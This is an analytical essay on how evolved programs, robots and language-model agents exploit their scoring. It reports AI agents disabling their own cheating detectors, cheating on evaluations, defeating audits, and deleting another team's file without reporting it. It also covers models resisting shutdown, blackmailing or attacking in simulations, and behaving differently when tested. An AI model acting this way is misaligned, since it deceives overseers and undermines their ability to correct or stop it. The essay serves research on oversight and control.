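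Random variation works best against exploits that depend on exact conditions. Ellefsen, Mouret and Clune evolved networks that had to learn which objects were food and which were poison. Because the two always alternated, the networks evolved to eat every other object without identifying it. Randomizing the order solved the problem. Seth's noisy simulator likewise favoured robots that looked for their charger over robots that followed a fixed route. Noise would not have stopped Sims's towers, though, because a tall creature also falls over on uneven ground.

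Researchers can also run separate tests to catch unwanted changes, but organisms in a system called Avida evolved to behave differently under test.

Another approach is to search without a target. Kenneth Stanley was breeding pictures on Picbreeder, a website where people choose which images will have offspring, when the eyes of an alien face moved down and began to look like wheels. A few choices later, he had a picture of a car, which nobody had been aiming for. The experience led Stanley and Joel Lehman to develop novelty search, which keeps the candidates whose outcomes differ most from earlier ones, rather than those with the highest scores.

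In Sims's world, novelty search would probably keep the first creatures that fell over. Once falling became common, newer movements would have an advantage. This prevents one exploit from taking over but doesn't exclude exploits, since a bug in the simulator can also produce something new. MAP-Elites, a related algorithm that keeps the best candidate of each type, produced both the elbow-walking robot and the forced gripper. People still have to decide which results are useful, and Lehman and colleagues advise researchers to watch what their agents do instead of relying on scores.

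### When language models write the mutations

GenProg changed programs more or less at random. In newer systems, a language model proposes each change, and the system keeps and copies candidates according to their scores. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) applied this method to coding agents that edit their own code. Each agent is a program that uses a fixed language model to solve programming tasks. In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents and has it write a modified version of itself. The system then tests the new version and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code.

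After 80 rounds, the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench, a programming benchmark, had risen from 20% to 50%. The improvement carried over to a different benchmark, where the best agent solved 28.9% of the tasks, compared with 14.2% for the original agent.

In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues tried to stop agents from faking tool use. The language model sometimes wrote out an imaginary test run, with successful results, instead of running the tests. To detect this, the agent's program put special markers in the record whenever it really used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model had imitated a tool call. An agent could score up to 2 points for using tools without faking.

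One agent reached 1.67 without cheating. Another got a perfect 2.0 after only two rounds of changes, because its new code no longer put the markers in the record. The model could still fake tool use, but the detector could no longer catch it. This is like deleting the files that contain the correct answers, except that the agent had been told to leave the markers alone. A comment in the new code describes the change as a move to a more structured format, so the model may not have intended to cheat, though selection would have favoured the change either way.

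This hack occurred even though Zhang and colleagues had hidden the detector's code from the agents. They found that such hacks were more frequent when the code was visible, so hiding a test seems to help.

The problem is common in AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that also evolves programs with a language model. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes how 11 mathematicians used it for three months and set up more than 2,300 experiments. In one, AlphaEvolve created a new kind of list and changed what its "length" meant. Before each experiment started, a second AI agent checked it for known loopholes. The check caught many common problems, but new ones still appeared, and users often had to stop a run, correct the measure and start again.

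*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports unintentional reward hacking in another use of AlphaEvolve, this time to search for better ways to read a language model's internal activity. The researchers first ran small trials and compared the scores with measures the search was not optimizing. A growing gap between the two can reveal a hack even if nobody knows how it works.

Sometimes the loophole is a missing check. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (2026) describes a search for programs that choose which items a language model should keep in its working memory. Two evolved programs exceeded the limit by keeping everything. The scorer didn't detect this, so the researchers added a check on the number of items. In another failure, a program changed code that was supposed to stay fixed. The standard prompt had not specified which parts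 were off limits to the language model.

A single hack can also ruin the rest of a search, because if it gets the highest score, it will become the parent of many new candidates and pass the trick on. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (2026) introduces Vesper, a system in which a separate agent reads each successful program and decides whether it solves the problem or exploits the scorer. Vesper bars suspected hacks from becoming parents.

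Exploits are easier to remove when the search changes a model's instructions instead of its code or weights. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) used a method called GEPA to evolve instructions under reward functions with known loopholes. The resulting instructions described the hacks in plain language. Deleting those passages improved the model's behaviour and kept the legitimate gains.

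### Does evolution invite less hacking than reinforcement learning?

Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, claim that training language models with evolution strategies leads to less reward hacking than reinforcement learning. Their method works directly on the model's weights:

1. The program makes 30 copies of the model and adds small random changes to the weights of each.
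2. Each copy answers the training questions and receives a reward.
3. The program moves the original weights towards the changes that did better than average and away from those that did worse.

If ε is the random change to a copy and z is how far its reward lies above or below the average, the update is

new weights = old weights + α × the average of z × ε

where α sets the size of the step. Qiu and colleagues compared this with GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method. In GRPO, the model gives several answers to each question, and gradient-based training makes the better ones more likely.

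For the test of reward hacking, they trained a model with 7 billion parameters to give short answers. The reward depended only on length:

reward = −|length of the answer − length of the shortest correct answer|

The shortest correct answer to "Name one primary color" is "Red". "%#@" also has three characters, so it earns the highest possible reward of 0, while "The colour red" earns −11. GRPO sometimes produced short nonsense like this, but stopped when Qiu and colleagues added a large enough penalty for moving away from the original model's behaviour. Evolution strategies achieved similar rewards and produced no such nonsense, even without a penalty.

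Qiu and colleagues hypothesise two reasons. GRPO tries random variations at every word, so it has many chances to find a symbol that earns reward. Evolution strategies vary the whole model and favour weights for which nearby settings also score well, so an exploit that needs very precise weights has little influence on the average.

The evidence comes from one task and one model. The main comparison had four runs at each of two settings for evolution strategies. Even if all eight runs were independent, finding no hacking in them would be consistent with a true hacking rate of up to about 31%, at 95% confidence. The reward also ignored whether answers were correct, so the result may apply more to one kind of nonsense than to cheating in general.

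An older case shows that evolution strategies can exploit loopholes. Lehman and colleagues recount how a team at the University of Freiburg used them to train an agent on the Atari game Q\*bert. The agent learned to lure an enemy into jumping off the edge with it, which earned points, and because of a bug the agent didn't lose a life. Another solution triggered a bug that made the platforms blink and the score climb. The best known score rose from around 24,000 to nearly a million. This is compatible with Qiu and colleagues' hypothesis if many slightly different networks could use the bugs, since evolution strategies may avoid only the exploits that small changes to a network would break.

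*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) offers a less direct comparison. It tested how well different methods found loopholes in three sets of regulations. The table shows the percentage of loopholes found.

| Regulations | Reinforcement learning | Evolving the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Historical | 61.3 | 53.4 |
| Synthetic | 52.0 | 52.4 |
| Fictional | 52.1 | 59.5 |

Neither method was consistently ahead. On the historical regulations, reinforcement learning kept finding new exploits after the researchers closed earlier ones. The evolutionary method changed prompts rather than weights, so these results cannot settle the claim about evolution strategies. Still, they give no reason to expect evolution in general to avoid loopholes.

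Evolution strategies may have other side effects. *Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) found that models trained with them lost earlier abilities. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) objects that this result came from one model, a small training set and a single test of earlier abilities. For now, changing the training method is a poor substitute for a better reward or a penalty that works.

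### How often current agents cheat

Recent tests of language-model agents measure how often the agents cheat, which the stories about evolved creatures do not. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in December 2026, gives the share of runs in which agents cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 1.1% for its GPT-6.2 Sol, compared with 8.0% for Google's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for Gemini 4 Hydrogen.

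*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports the highest cheating rate, 62.8%, for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. In one scenario, an agent had to free space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting this. Like Sims's creatures when they covered the ground, the agent did what was measured in a way that nobody wanted.

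Other tests give quite different rates. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, tested 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks and checked every run for cheating. When the models weren't specifically told not to cheat, 37.1% of their successes involved cheating, such as searching the internet for a published solution. Excluding those successes lowered the average success rate from 41.5% to 26.1%. The UK's AI Security Institute warns of the same distortion in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, after finding cheating in all of its tests of what models can do.

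These percentages depend on how easy it is to cheat and what the testers count as cheating, so a model's low rate in Gray Swan's scenarios doesn't show how it would behave in a cybersecurity test, where it may be able to find published solutions with a single search.

### When an agent can understand the scoring

An evolved exploit begins as a chance change and spreads only after it has raised a score. The program that deleted GenProg's files had no representation of the test or its purpose. A language-model agent can read a description of its task, work out how someone might check the result and look for a way around the check before cheating has ever been rewarded. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) argues that models can learn to treat the evaluator as separate from the task, which would let them reuse a cheating strategy on other tasks.

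*When Does Randomized Oversight Align AI Agents That Can Conceal?* (Gans and Holden, 2026) describes an independent investigation by METR and Redwood, two AI safety research groups, into how OpenAI agents behaved in a cybersecurity test in July 2026. The investigation found that the agents had searched for exposed credentials largely to learn how the test scored them. They expected a check on how they had obtained their answers and tried to defeat it, although the real scorer made no such check. Selection cannot respond to an expected rule in this way, because it acts only on scores that a program has actually given.

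Designers can also tell an agent not to cheat if it understands instructions, which Sims's creatures did not. In Kouremetis's tests, explicit prohibitions and a warning that cheating meant failure reduced the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%. But four models cheated more after such instructions, and the remaining cheating shifted from internet searches to probing the test's own infrastructure, much as closing one route in Krcah's jumping experiments made another more important.

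Checks may have a similar effect. In Gans and Holden's economic model, agents that still cheat under stronger audits hide it better. Even rare audits can deter cheating if the evidence survives attempts to conceal it and the agent can't learn in advance when an audit will happen.

Agents that understand a cheat can also copy it from one another without inheriting anything. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking in AI Agent Swarms* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with six language models and 20,111 agents. The agents worked on coding problems and could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions. When the record was empty and agents knew that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated, compared with 94% after seeing an accepted cheat.

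Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were also more likely to cheat on a new problem with an empty record. 70% of them did, compared with 32% of agents that had previously seen only an empty record. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

Rejecting the cheats did little to stop agents from copying them. Most agents copied a cheat even when the record labelled it as rejected, and 34% cheated after seeing that an AI reviewer had rejected one. Vesper can keep a cheat from spreading through a population of programs by barring it from having offspring. But language-model agents can learn the cheat from the record of its rejection, so designers may also need to hide rejected work from other agents.

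## Keeping evolving populations under control

Years before Vesper, Charles Ofria of Michigan State University tried a similar filter on Avida, a system of small computer programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete for resources. He wanted to stop the programs from evolving to copy themselves faster. The programs got past his filter in two ways before he found a version that worked.

### Programs that stopped copying under test

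An Avida program can earn extra processor time by solving small computational problems, and the extra time lets it copy itself sooner. Ofria was studying something else. Under heavy mutation, a population may evolve programs that mutations damage less, and he could measure this effect more directly if copying speeds stayed the same. Lehman and colleagues describe the check he set up:

1. The system paused whenever a mutation occurred.
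2. It ran the mutant in an isolated test environment and measured how fast it copied itself.
3. If the mutant was faster than its parent, the system deleted it.
4. Otherwise, the mutant stayed in the population.

Copying speeds stayed level at first but later began to rise. Ofria discovered that the test environment always supplied the same input numbers, and that the programs had evolved to stop copying themselves when they received those numbers. They passed the test because they seemed unable to copy themselves at all, but in the normal environment they copied themselves faster than their ancestors had.

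Two ordinary mutations could produce this result. Suppose the test always supplies the number 17, and a mutation makes a program stop whenever it reads a 17. The program passes because it is slower than its parent, and it loses almost nothing in the normal environment, where that number rarely comes up. A later mutation then makes one of its descendants twice as fast. When the test supplies a 17, the descendant stops and the system records a speed of zero. It therefore survives and multiplies, and its offspring also stop at 17.

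The filter deleted faster programs that lacked the behavior and kept those that had it, so the behavior spread without any program needing to understand that it was being tested.

Ofria next drew the test inputs at random from the same range as in the normal environment. This helped, but speeds still rose. The programs now used the random inputs so that they solved the speed-giving problems only some of the time. A program that solved them half the time had a 50% chance of looking slow during its test.

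That gamble pays because the system tests a mutant only once, while the benefit of faster copying keeps growing. Suppose ordinary programs double in number every hour, and the gamblers copy themselves 1.5 times as fast on average. If the test deletes half of the gamblers at the start, their number relative to ordinary programs changes over t hours by a factor of

0.5 × 2^(0.5t)

They make up the loss in two hours, and after ten hours their relative number has grown 16-fold. The calculation leaves out limited space and further mutations. Each further mutation would bring another test.

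Ofria finally stopped the increase by tracking copying speeds along each line of descent and removing any program that would otherwise have outpaced its ancestors. A program could no longer benefit from copying faster without being detected. But this method requires a complete record of every program and its ancestors, which is much easier to keep in a simulator than for machines operating in the real world.

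### Robots that reproduce when they meet

Some researchers want robots to keep evolving after people send them into mines, disaster areas or space. In embodied evolution, robots reproduce by exchanging genomes with others they meet, and no central program ranks them. A genome is usually the list of weights for a robot's neural network. A robot has "offspring" when another robot starts running a mutated copy of its controller, so the number of robots stays the same. *Embodied Evolution in Collective Robotics* (Bredeche, Haasdijk and Prieto, 2017) traces the term "embodied evolution" to a 1999 paper by Sevan Ficici, Richard Watson and Jordan Pollack. Work on such populations continues, for example in *Population Dynamics in ARIEL Robotics Systems Featuring Embodied Evolution via Spatial Mating* (2026).

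Designers give up a lot of control in such a system. They can still define a task and have each robot measure its own performance, but a robot also has to meet others to pass on its genome. Evolution may therefore favour robots that are good at meeting others over robots that do the task well.

The mEDEA algorithm gives robots no task. Bredeche, Montanier and colleagues designed it for robots whose surroundings nobody knows in advance (*Environment-driven Distributed Evolutionary Adaptation in a Population of Autonomous Robotic Agents*, 2012). Each robot drives around for a fixed time and broadcasts its genome to any robot within range. It then deletes its own genome, picks one at random from those it has received, and mutates it slightly. A robot that has received none stands still until another comes close enough to send one.

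Although each robot chooses at random, some genomes spread much better than others. The expected number of copies of a genome is

the sum, over all the robots it reaches, of 1 / (number of genomes that robot has received)

Genomes are selected only by how widely they spread, which nobody has to calculate. A genome that reaches ten robots, each of which has received five genomes, leaves two copies on average. One that reaches only two such robots leaves 0.4 on average and will probably disappear.

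Bredeche, Montanier and colleagues tested populations of 100 simulated robots in an arena with obstacles. For 75 generations the robots needed no energy. The researchers then suddenly changed the rules so that each robot needed about four pieces of food to get through a generation of 400 steps. The number of active robots fell sharply and then recovered as foraging evolved. Only 3 of 100 populations died out. The surviving robots gathered about as much energy as they used, probably because spending more time on food would have left less time to meet other robots.

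In another experiment, the robots could sense the direction and distance of a "sun" that gave them no energy or other direct benefit. Every 50 generations it moved to the opposite side of the arena. Bredeche, Montanier and colleagues varied the population size and radio range, then examined one run for each combination. The robots came to gather at the sun in 59% of these runs and on the side away from it in 8%. In 3%, both behaviors were present at once. The population died out in 20%, and the rest showed no lasting or clear pattern involving the sun. Among runs with populations of 50 or more, the robots came to gather at the sun in 85%.

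The sun was useful only as a meeting place. A robot that drove there met other robots, which then carried its genome and drove there too. Reaching the sun was an emergent goal that depended on what the rest of the population did.

The experiment also worked with up to 20 real robots in an arena of 2.8 by 2.3 metres. In one run with 19 robots, the robots developed a habit of going to the sun, lost it after about 400 seconds, and then regained it more strongly. When an experimenter moved the sun, the number of active robots fell from 19 to 14 but soon recovered to 18, and the group slowly moved to the sun's new position. A person could steer the group by moving one object, but only while the habit lasted. In other runs, robots that ignored the sun did not react when it moved.

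### Making useful work count

A population that evolves only to spread is not selected to do anything for its owners. MONEE (Multi-Objective and Open-Ended Evolution) adds a second stage of selection. *Combining Environment-Driven Adaptation and Task-Driven Optimisation in Evolutionary Robotics* (Haasdijk, Bredeche and Eiben, 2014) tested it with 100 simulated robots that could collect red and green pucks by driving over them. The arena always held 150 pucks of each colour.

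A robot is active for about 2,000 steps and then stands still for 200 steps as an "egg". Active robots that pass an egg give it their genome and the number of pucks they have collected. When the egg phase ends, the robot ranks the genomes it received by puck count and is more likely to choose a high-ranked one. A robot must therefore pass eggs to have any chance of offspring, and collecting pucks improves that chance.

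Over 64 runs, robots learned to collect far more pucks than robots in a comparison group, whose eggs chose genomes at random, as in mEDEA. Eggs in both groups received about 40 genomes per 1,000 steps, so selection for useful work did not weaken reproduction. But this was a favourable case, because driving around a lot brought robots to both eggs and pucks.

*Combining Conflicting Environmental and Task Requirements in Evolutionary Robotics* (Haasdijk, 2015) created a conflict by making the pucks poisonous. Each puck took away a fixed percentage of a robot's remaining life. After five pucks, a robot that started with 1,000 steps left would have about 328 at a poison level of 20% and about 31 at 50%.

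Robots evolved to avoid the poisonous pucks when eggs chose at random, but kept collecting them when eggs chose by the number of pucks. At poison levels up to 20%, these robots ended up collecting pucks at almost the same rate per active step as with harmless pucks. The rate fell noticeably at 50%, but the population still collected many more pucks than robots that had harmless pucks and eggs that chose at random.

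Haasdijk explains this by comparing the strength of the two kinds of selection. At every poison level, the number of pucks a robot collected was more closely related to its number of offspring than distance travelled was in the comparison group, though the difference was small at 50%. Selection for work can therefore overpower selection for a long life. This is useful if the robots are cheap and the work is urgent, but robots may also shorten their lives for a task that their owners have overvalued. The balance would probably change if the robots were more spread out, because an egg that receives only one genome has no others to select from.

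Rewarding work with a longer life is less reliable. In *Increasing Reward in Biased Natural Selection Decreases Task Performance* (Haasdijk, 2016), eggs chose genomes at random, but each puck a robot collected extended its life. The robots learned to collect pucks, but they collected fewer as the bonus increased. One reason was that longer lives gave robots fewer opportunities to spread their genomes, presumably because fewer robots were eggs at any moment. The larger bonus also weakened selection when robots did get an opportunity.

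### Stopping robots from doing only the easiest task

A population with two tasks may concentrate on whichever is easier or already more common. MONEE counters this with an exchange rate that makes a task's credits worth more the rarer they are. Each egg calculates the rate from the genomes it has received.

Suppose the robots that contributed genomes to an egg collected 30 green pucks and 10 red ones in total. A red puck then counts as much as three green ones. A robot that collected nine green pucks and one red scores 9 + 3 = 12. One that collected four of each scores 4 + 12 = 16 and ranks higher, although it collected fewer pucks. If red pucks later become the more common kind, green ones will count for more.

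The exchange rate made no significant difference when robots could collect both colours freely. Haasdijk, Bredeche and Eiben then slowed robots that mixed colours, so that a robot with equal numbers of each colour moved at half speed. Under this penalty, most populations ended up collecting almost entirely one colour without the exchange rate, but collected the two in roughly equal amounts with it.

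Designers also didn't need to set each task's value precisely. Even when a green puck earned 100 times as many credits as a red one, robots still put considerable effort into red pucks. Fixed weights can lead an agent to ignore food or water, but the weights in this system change as soon as the population neglects a task.

However, the exchange rate worked by encouraging individual robots to do both jobs. When the penalty for mixing was so high that each robot had to specialise, most populations still settled on one colour despite the exchange rate, rather than keeping both red and green specialists.

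MONEE also depends on accurate counts of completed work. In these simulations a genome controlled only a robot's movements, so no mutation could falsify the robot's count. Robots that could rewrite their own software would not have this protection. The coding agent that removed the markers from its own tool record did something similar to falsifying its count.

### A place of reproduction that people can shut

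Controllers can spread by radio, but new robot bodies need parts and assembly. Eiben, Ellers and colleagues (2021), in *Robot Evolution*, consider robots whose bodies also evolve, with 3D printers making some parts and robot arms adding batteries, sensors and processors. They foresee three kinds of harm. These robots could multiply until they use up local resources, or evolve harmful ways of doing their job, such as dismantling houses for the stone. They could also become so capable that they end up arranging people's lives.

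Eiben and colleagues' main safeguard is to let robots reproduce only in one or a few centres. Staff there could limit the number of new robots, test each one before release, and halt reproduction with a "kill switch". The researchers also discuss two other controls and raise objections to all three.

| Control | Intended effect | Main objections |
|---|---|---|
| Central reproduction | Limits numbers and lets people halt reproduction | Robots might find another way to reproduce, or people might hesitate to use the switch |
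| Prediction | Warns people where evolution is heading | Accurate models are beyond current methods, and robots might stop sharing data |
| Built-in values | Keep robots from wanting to reproduce elsewhere | Mutations can change the values |

They consider it very unlikely that robots would find a way to reproduce outside the centre. Making a processor or a battery requires industrial manufacturing, so controlling the supply of one essential part would add protection. Ellery and Eiben's *To evolve or not to evolve* (2019) proposes this for machines that would copy themselves using lunar material. The machines would need sodium and chlorine from Earth, so people could stop replication by withholding those elements.

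The more serious objection is that the people who control the switch might hesitate to use it, even if no robot plans to influence them. Robots with big eyes or appealing sounds might get extra energy from people or be allowed to reproduce more often, so selection would favour those features, and staff might then be reluctant to shut the centre. Some might also come to see the robots as a form of life and wonder whether stopping their evolution is more like killing than turning off a machine.

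A switch that stops reproduction also leaves existing robots running. If they can exchange controllers as mEDEA's robots do, their behaviour can keep evolving after the centre has closed. The safeguard therefore has to cover software as well as bodies, for example by installing new controllers only at the centre. That restriction would remove much of the on-site adaptation that makes embodied evolution attractive.

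Testing new robots before release has the same weakness as Ofria's first check. If a harmful behaviour helps robots reproduce, selection will favour robots that show it only after release. Occasional harm is also hard to catch. A robot that causes harm on one day in twenty has a 95% chance of passing a one-day test, and about a 60% chance of passing ten independent ones.

Ofria's final method is to follow robots and their descendants after release. Eiben and colleagues recommend a compulsory data recorder, like an aircraft's black box, and note that people could log the whole family tree. But Bredeche and colleagues point out in their review that close supervision may be impossible in the places where autonomous robots would be most useful.

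### Selecting models by their tests

Developers train different versions of a language model, test them, and build on those that do well. Some writers compare this to domestication, although language models do not breed. As in Avida, testing can remove some faults while leaving those it doesn't detect.

Suppose 80 of 100 versions of a model behave well, 18 misbehave openly, and 2 misbehave only outside tests. A test that catches all open misbehaviour removes the 18, so the share of bad versions falls from 20% to about 2.4%. The test is worth running, but repeating it will never find the last two. If their hidden misbehaviour makes them seem more useful, developers who pick the most useful version may well choose one of them.

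Selection among finished models is much weaker than selection in Avida, where a huge number of mutants can appear over many generations. Choosing one version out of 100 provides less information than seven coin tosses, which is far too little to build a complex way of recognising tests from scratch. Such a choice can only favour an ability that training has already produced. But current language models can often recognise evaluations, and some behave differently when they do.

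The pressure becomes much stronger if developers train a model directly on its test results, because training adjusts the weights towards passing. Keeping some tests out of both training and selection avoids this, as long as developers don't keep changing the model until it passes those too. Developers can adapt Ofria's second check by making tests resemble normal use, and his third by comparing each version with its predecessors in actual use. But developers of a widely used model can examine only a small part of what it does.

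Agents that share text are closer to mEDEA's robots. An instruction that leads agents to copy it into notes that other agents read can spread whether or not it helps with their work. Vaid's agents picked up cheats from a shared record this way. Attaching a measure of useful work to each note, as MONEE does with genomes, could favour better instructions, but only if the agents cannot alter the measure.

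A company that keeps its model's weights on its own secure computers already has something like a reproduction centre, because only the company can copy or retrain the model, and it can stop doing so. Once it publishes the weights, anyone with suitable computers can copy and modify the model, and no single switch can stop them.

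## Survival behaviour in language-model agents

A company can reliably shut down its own copies of a model only if agents running on that model don't interfere. Researchers have therefore looked for signs that language models act to keep themselves running. Some have put the models into artificial-life worlds much like those of the 1990s, where an agent dies if it runs out of energy.

### Food, sharing and killing

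Masumori and Ikegami (2025), in *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, based their world on Sugarscape, a 1996 simulation in which simple agents compete for resources on a grid. In their version, a language model controls each agent. At every step the model receives a description of the agent's surroundings and replies with an action. Moving uses 2 units of energy, staying put uses 1 and reproducing uses 150, while a piece of food provides 50. An agent can give energy to a neighbour, or kill the neighbour and take its energy. An agent that runs out of energy dies.

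The prompt explains these rules without giving the agent an aim, but it is not neutral. It includes the option to "attack and kill" others for their energy, the agent's age in "steps survived", a list of its descendants and a request for its "thoughts and feelings". Masumori and Ikegami got similar results with milder words for killing, but they kept the other cues.

Masumori and Ikegami first gave a population of GPT-4o mini agents plenty of food and disabled sharing and attacks. The population grew exponentially. They then allowed all actions and capped the population at 60. GPT-4o agents shared often and attacked occasionally, while GPT-4.1 mini agents kept trying to reproduce and shared little.

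The most extreme test put two agents side by side with 20 units each and no food anywhere, so killing the other could extend the killer's life by at most about 20 steps. In a separate test, the prompt told a single agent to collect treasure to the north within 20 steps. The path was safe in one version and crossed a poison zone in the other, where the prompt also warned that an agent stepping on the poison would die soon. The table gives percentages of trials.

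| Model | Attacked | Attacked when told it was a game | Shared | Did the task, safe path | Did the task, poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 83 | 17 | 0 | 100 | 33 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 33 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0 | 0 | 17 | 100 | 100 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0 | 0 | 83 | 100 | 33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 50 | 50 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
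| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 83 |

Every rate is a multiple of one sixth, so each probably comes from six trials. If so, GPT-4o's drop from 83% to 17% was from five attacks in six trials to one, and chance alone would produce a gap that large about 8% of the time. The paper's text and table report opposite effects of the game wording on Gemini 2.5 Flash. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked, although Masumori and Ikegami associate aggression with larger models.

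Refusing to cross the poison may not have conflicted with the task, since a dead agent cannot collect treasure. The three models that always complied got only about 6.7 cells north on average, compared with 13 or 14 on the safe path, which suggests that the poison killed them on the way. If so, an agent that refused gave up nothing it could have achieved, and its refusal is not clear evidence for the paper's interpretation that self-preservation overrode the task. A clearer test would let the agent complete its task by dying.

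*The Energy Society* (Hansen, Tonini and colleagues, 2026) came closer to such a test. Its agents lose energy for every word they generate, gain it by answering questions correctly, and shut down when it runs out. Their prompt includes an instruction to survive. When an instruction to maximise the whole group's energy was added, some agents gave energy to revive others and shut down as a result. A written goal could outweigh an explicit instruction to survive.

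### Survival against ethics

Waldner and Miikkulainen (2025), in *The Odyssey of the Fittest*, also made survival the aim, but asked how it affected ethical conduct. GPT-4o wrote the scenarios of a text adventure, each with four possible actions, and labelled every action as leading to survival or death. It also gave each action an ethical score based on a list of values, in which love scored 100, altruism 98, and selfishness and cruelty 0. The scores were then rescaled to 0–1.

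Three agents played. Two were Bayesian neural networks, which draw their weights from probability distributions instead of using fixed values. A genetic algorithm called NEAT evolved the structure and weights of one, and variational inference, a gradient-based method, adjusted the distributions of the other. The third agent was GPT-4o itself. Each agent estimated the chance of surviving each action. The networks learned from how well their estimates matched the labels:

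loss = −log(probability the agent gave to the outcome that occurred)

An agent that predicts a 90% chance of survival for an action has a loss of 0.11 if the label is survival and 2.30 if it is death. The evolved network's fitness was the negative of its average loss, so evolution selected it for predicting survival rather than for staying alive. Ethical scores never counted towards fitness.

The agents played 500 scenarios at each of three danger levels and then 300 at mixed levels. The table shows the average ethical score of choices with each outcome.

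| Danger, out of 10 | Choices that led to survival | Choices that led to death |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| 8 | 0.63 | 0.79 |

Ethical choices were safer at low danger and riskier at high danger. As danger rose, the ethical scores of GPT-4o and the network trained by variational inference fell significantly. The evolved network's scores also fell, but this could easily be chance, since there were only three data points. Among the evolved candidates, fitness and ethical score were unrelated at every stage.

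Waldner and Miikkulainen conclude that selecting for survival increases the risk of unethical behaviour. However, they told the storyteller to make ethical decisions generally harder to reconcile with survival at higher danger. The ethics score of an agent that only picked actions that let it survive would therefore fall from about 0.78 to 0.63, whatever its attitude to ethics. The experiment shows that an agent will sacrifice a value that its score leaves out, as the creatures that fell over instead of walking did. It can't show how often survival and ethics conflict outside a game written to make them conflict.

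### Imitation and role-play

GPT-4o attacked other agents in the Sugarscape world even though nobody had told it to survive. Masumori and Ikegami suggest this is because human writing is full of reasoning about survival, which models learn to reproduce. To test this, researchers would have to train otherwise identical models with and without such text.

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) tested how text about AI in the training data affects a model's choices. The study trained models with 6.9 billion parameters and asked them to choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in thousands of scenarios. The misaligned action often involved avoiding shutdown or gaining resources. A model trained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Filtering out most text about AI lowered the rate to 31%. Adding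 documents about badly behaved AI to the ordinary text raised it to 51%, and adding documents about well-behaved AI lowered it to 9%. After the same assistant training, the model given good examples still chose the misaligned action much less often than the ordinary model.

Training text about AI therefore affects models' choices, but the score combines self-preservation with deception and other faults. The filtered model was also still trained on text about people and animals struggling to survive, to which Masumori and Ikegami attribute survival behaviour. Removing that text as well would be much harder, and no one appears to have tried it.

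A related explanation is that the model is role-playing, continuing a story about a character the prompt sets up. If so, changing the character should change the behaviour even when the threat stays the same. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested this at Anthropic in *Teaching Claude Why*. In an invented scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the story was not named Claude. They think the model treats such prompts as the opening of a dramatic story and falls back on how AIs behave in its training text.

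Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on fictional stories about AIs that behave well. The stories did not target blackmail, but training on a large set of them, along with documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude, cut the blackmail rate in another scenario from 65% to 19%. Models seem to combine role-play and imitation here, taking their role from the prompt and imitating how the training text portrays that role.

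An older result, cited in *SurvAIval* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), fits less well with the idea that the model is only acting out a story. Claude Opus 4 blackmailed in 55% of runs where it stated that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% where it called it an evaluation. If it were only acting, recognising the situation as fiction should make little difference. But the runs were grouped by the model's own comments, so the two groups may also have differed in other ways.

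### Survival as a means to a task

An agent with unfinished work has a reason to stay on, just as the recharging robot could score more points by staying charged. The agent should comply with a shutdown once its work is finished, or once it knows that shutdown takes priority. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* describes control experiments for both conditions, in a setting adapted from Palisade Research, an AI safety group. Gemini 2.5 Pro had to request a series of maths problems and then submit all its answers. Partway through, a message warned that requesting the next problem would trigger a shutdown.

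| Condition | Complied immediately |
|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Told in advance to allow shutdown | 84% |
| Told that allowing shutdown takes priority | 100% |
| The same, and told it would be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown only after the task | 100% |

Each figure comes from 1,000 runs. Even an attempt to save work first counted as failing to comply. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in the last three conditions, over 500 runs each. The threat of being wiped made no difference once the instructions were clear, although it should have mattered to a model with a strong drive to survive.

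A commenter on the post objected that a model may still work out that staying on would help it, but give more weight to an explicit order. Palisade's clearer instructions had reduced resistance to shutdown but not eliminated it. Google DeepMind accepts that a mild preference for survival could remain, but thinks behaviour in this setting depends too much on wording to measure that preference.

### A preference produced by training

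Training could also give a model a tendency to avoid shutdown even without a dramatic story or an unfinished task. The most direct way to check this is to test the same model before and after a stage of training. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) recounts an early result from Perez and colleagues in 2023, in which models expressed a stronger preference for avoiding shutdown after more reinforcement learning from human feedback. That evidence came from questionnaires, which record a model's answers rather than its actions.

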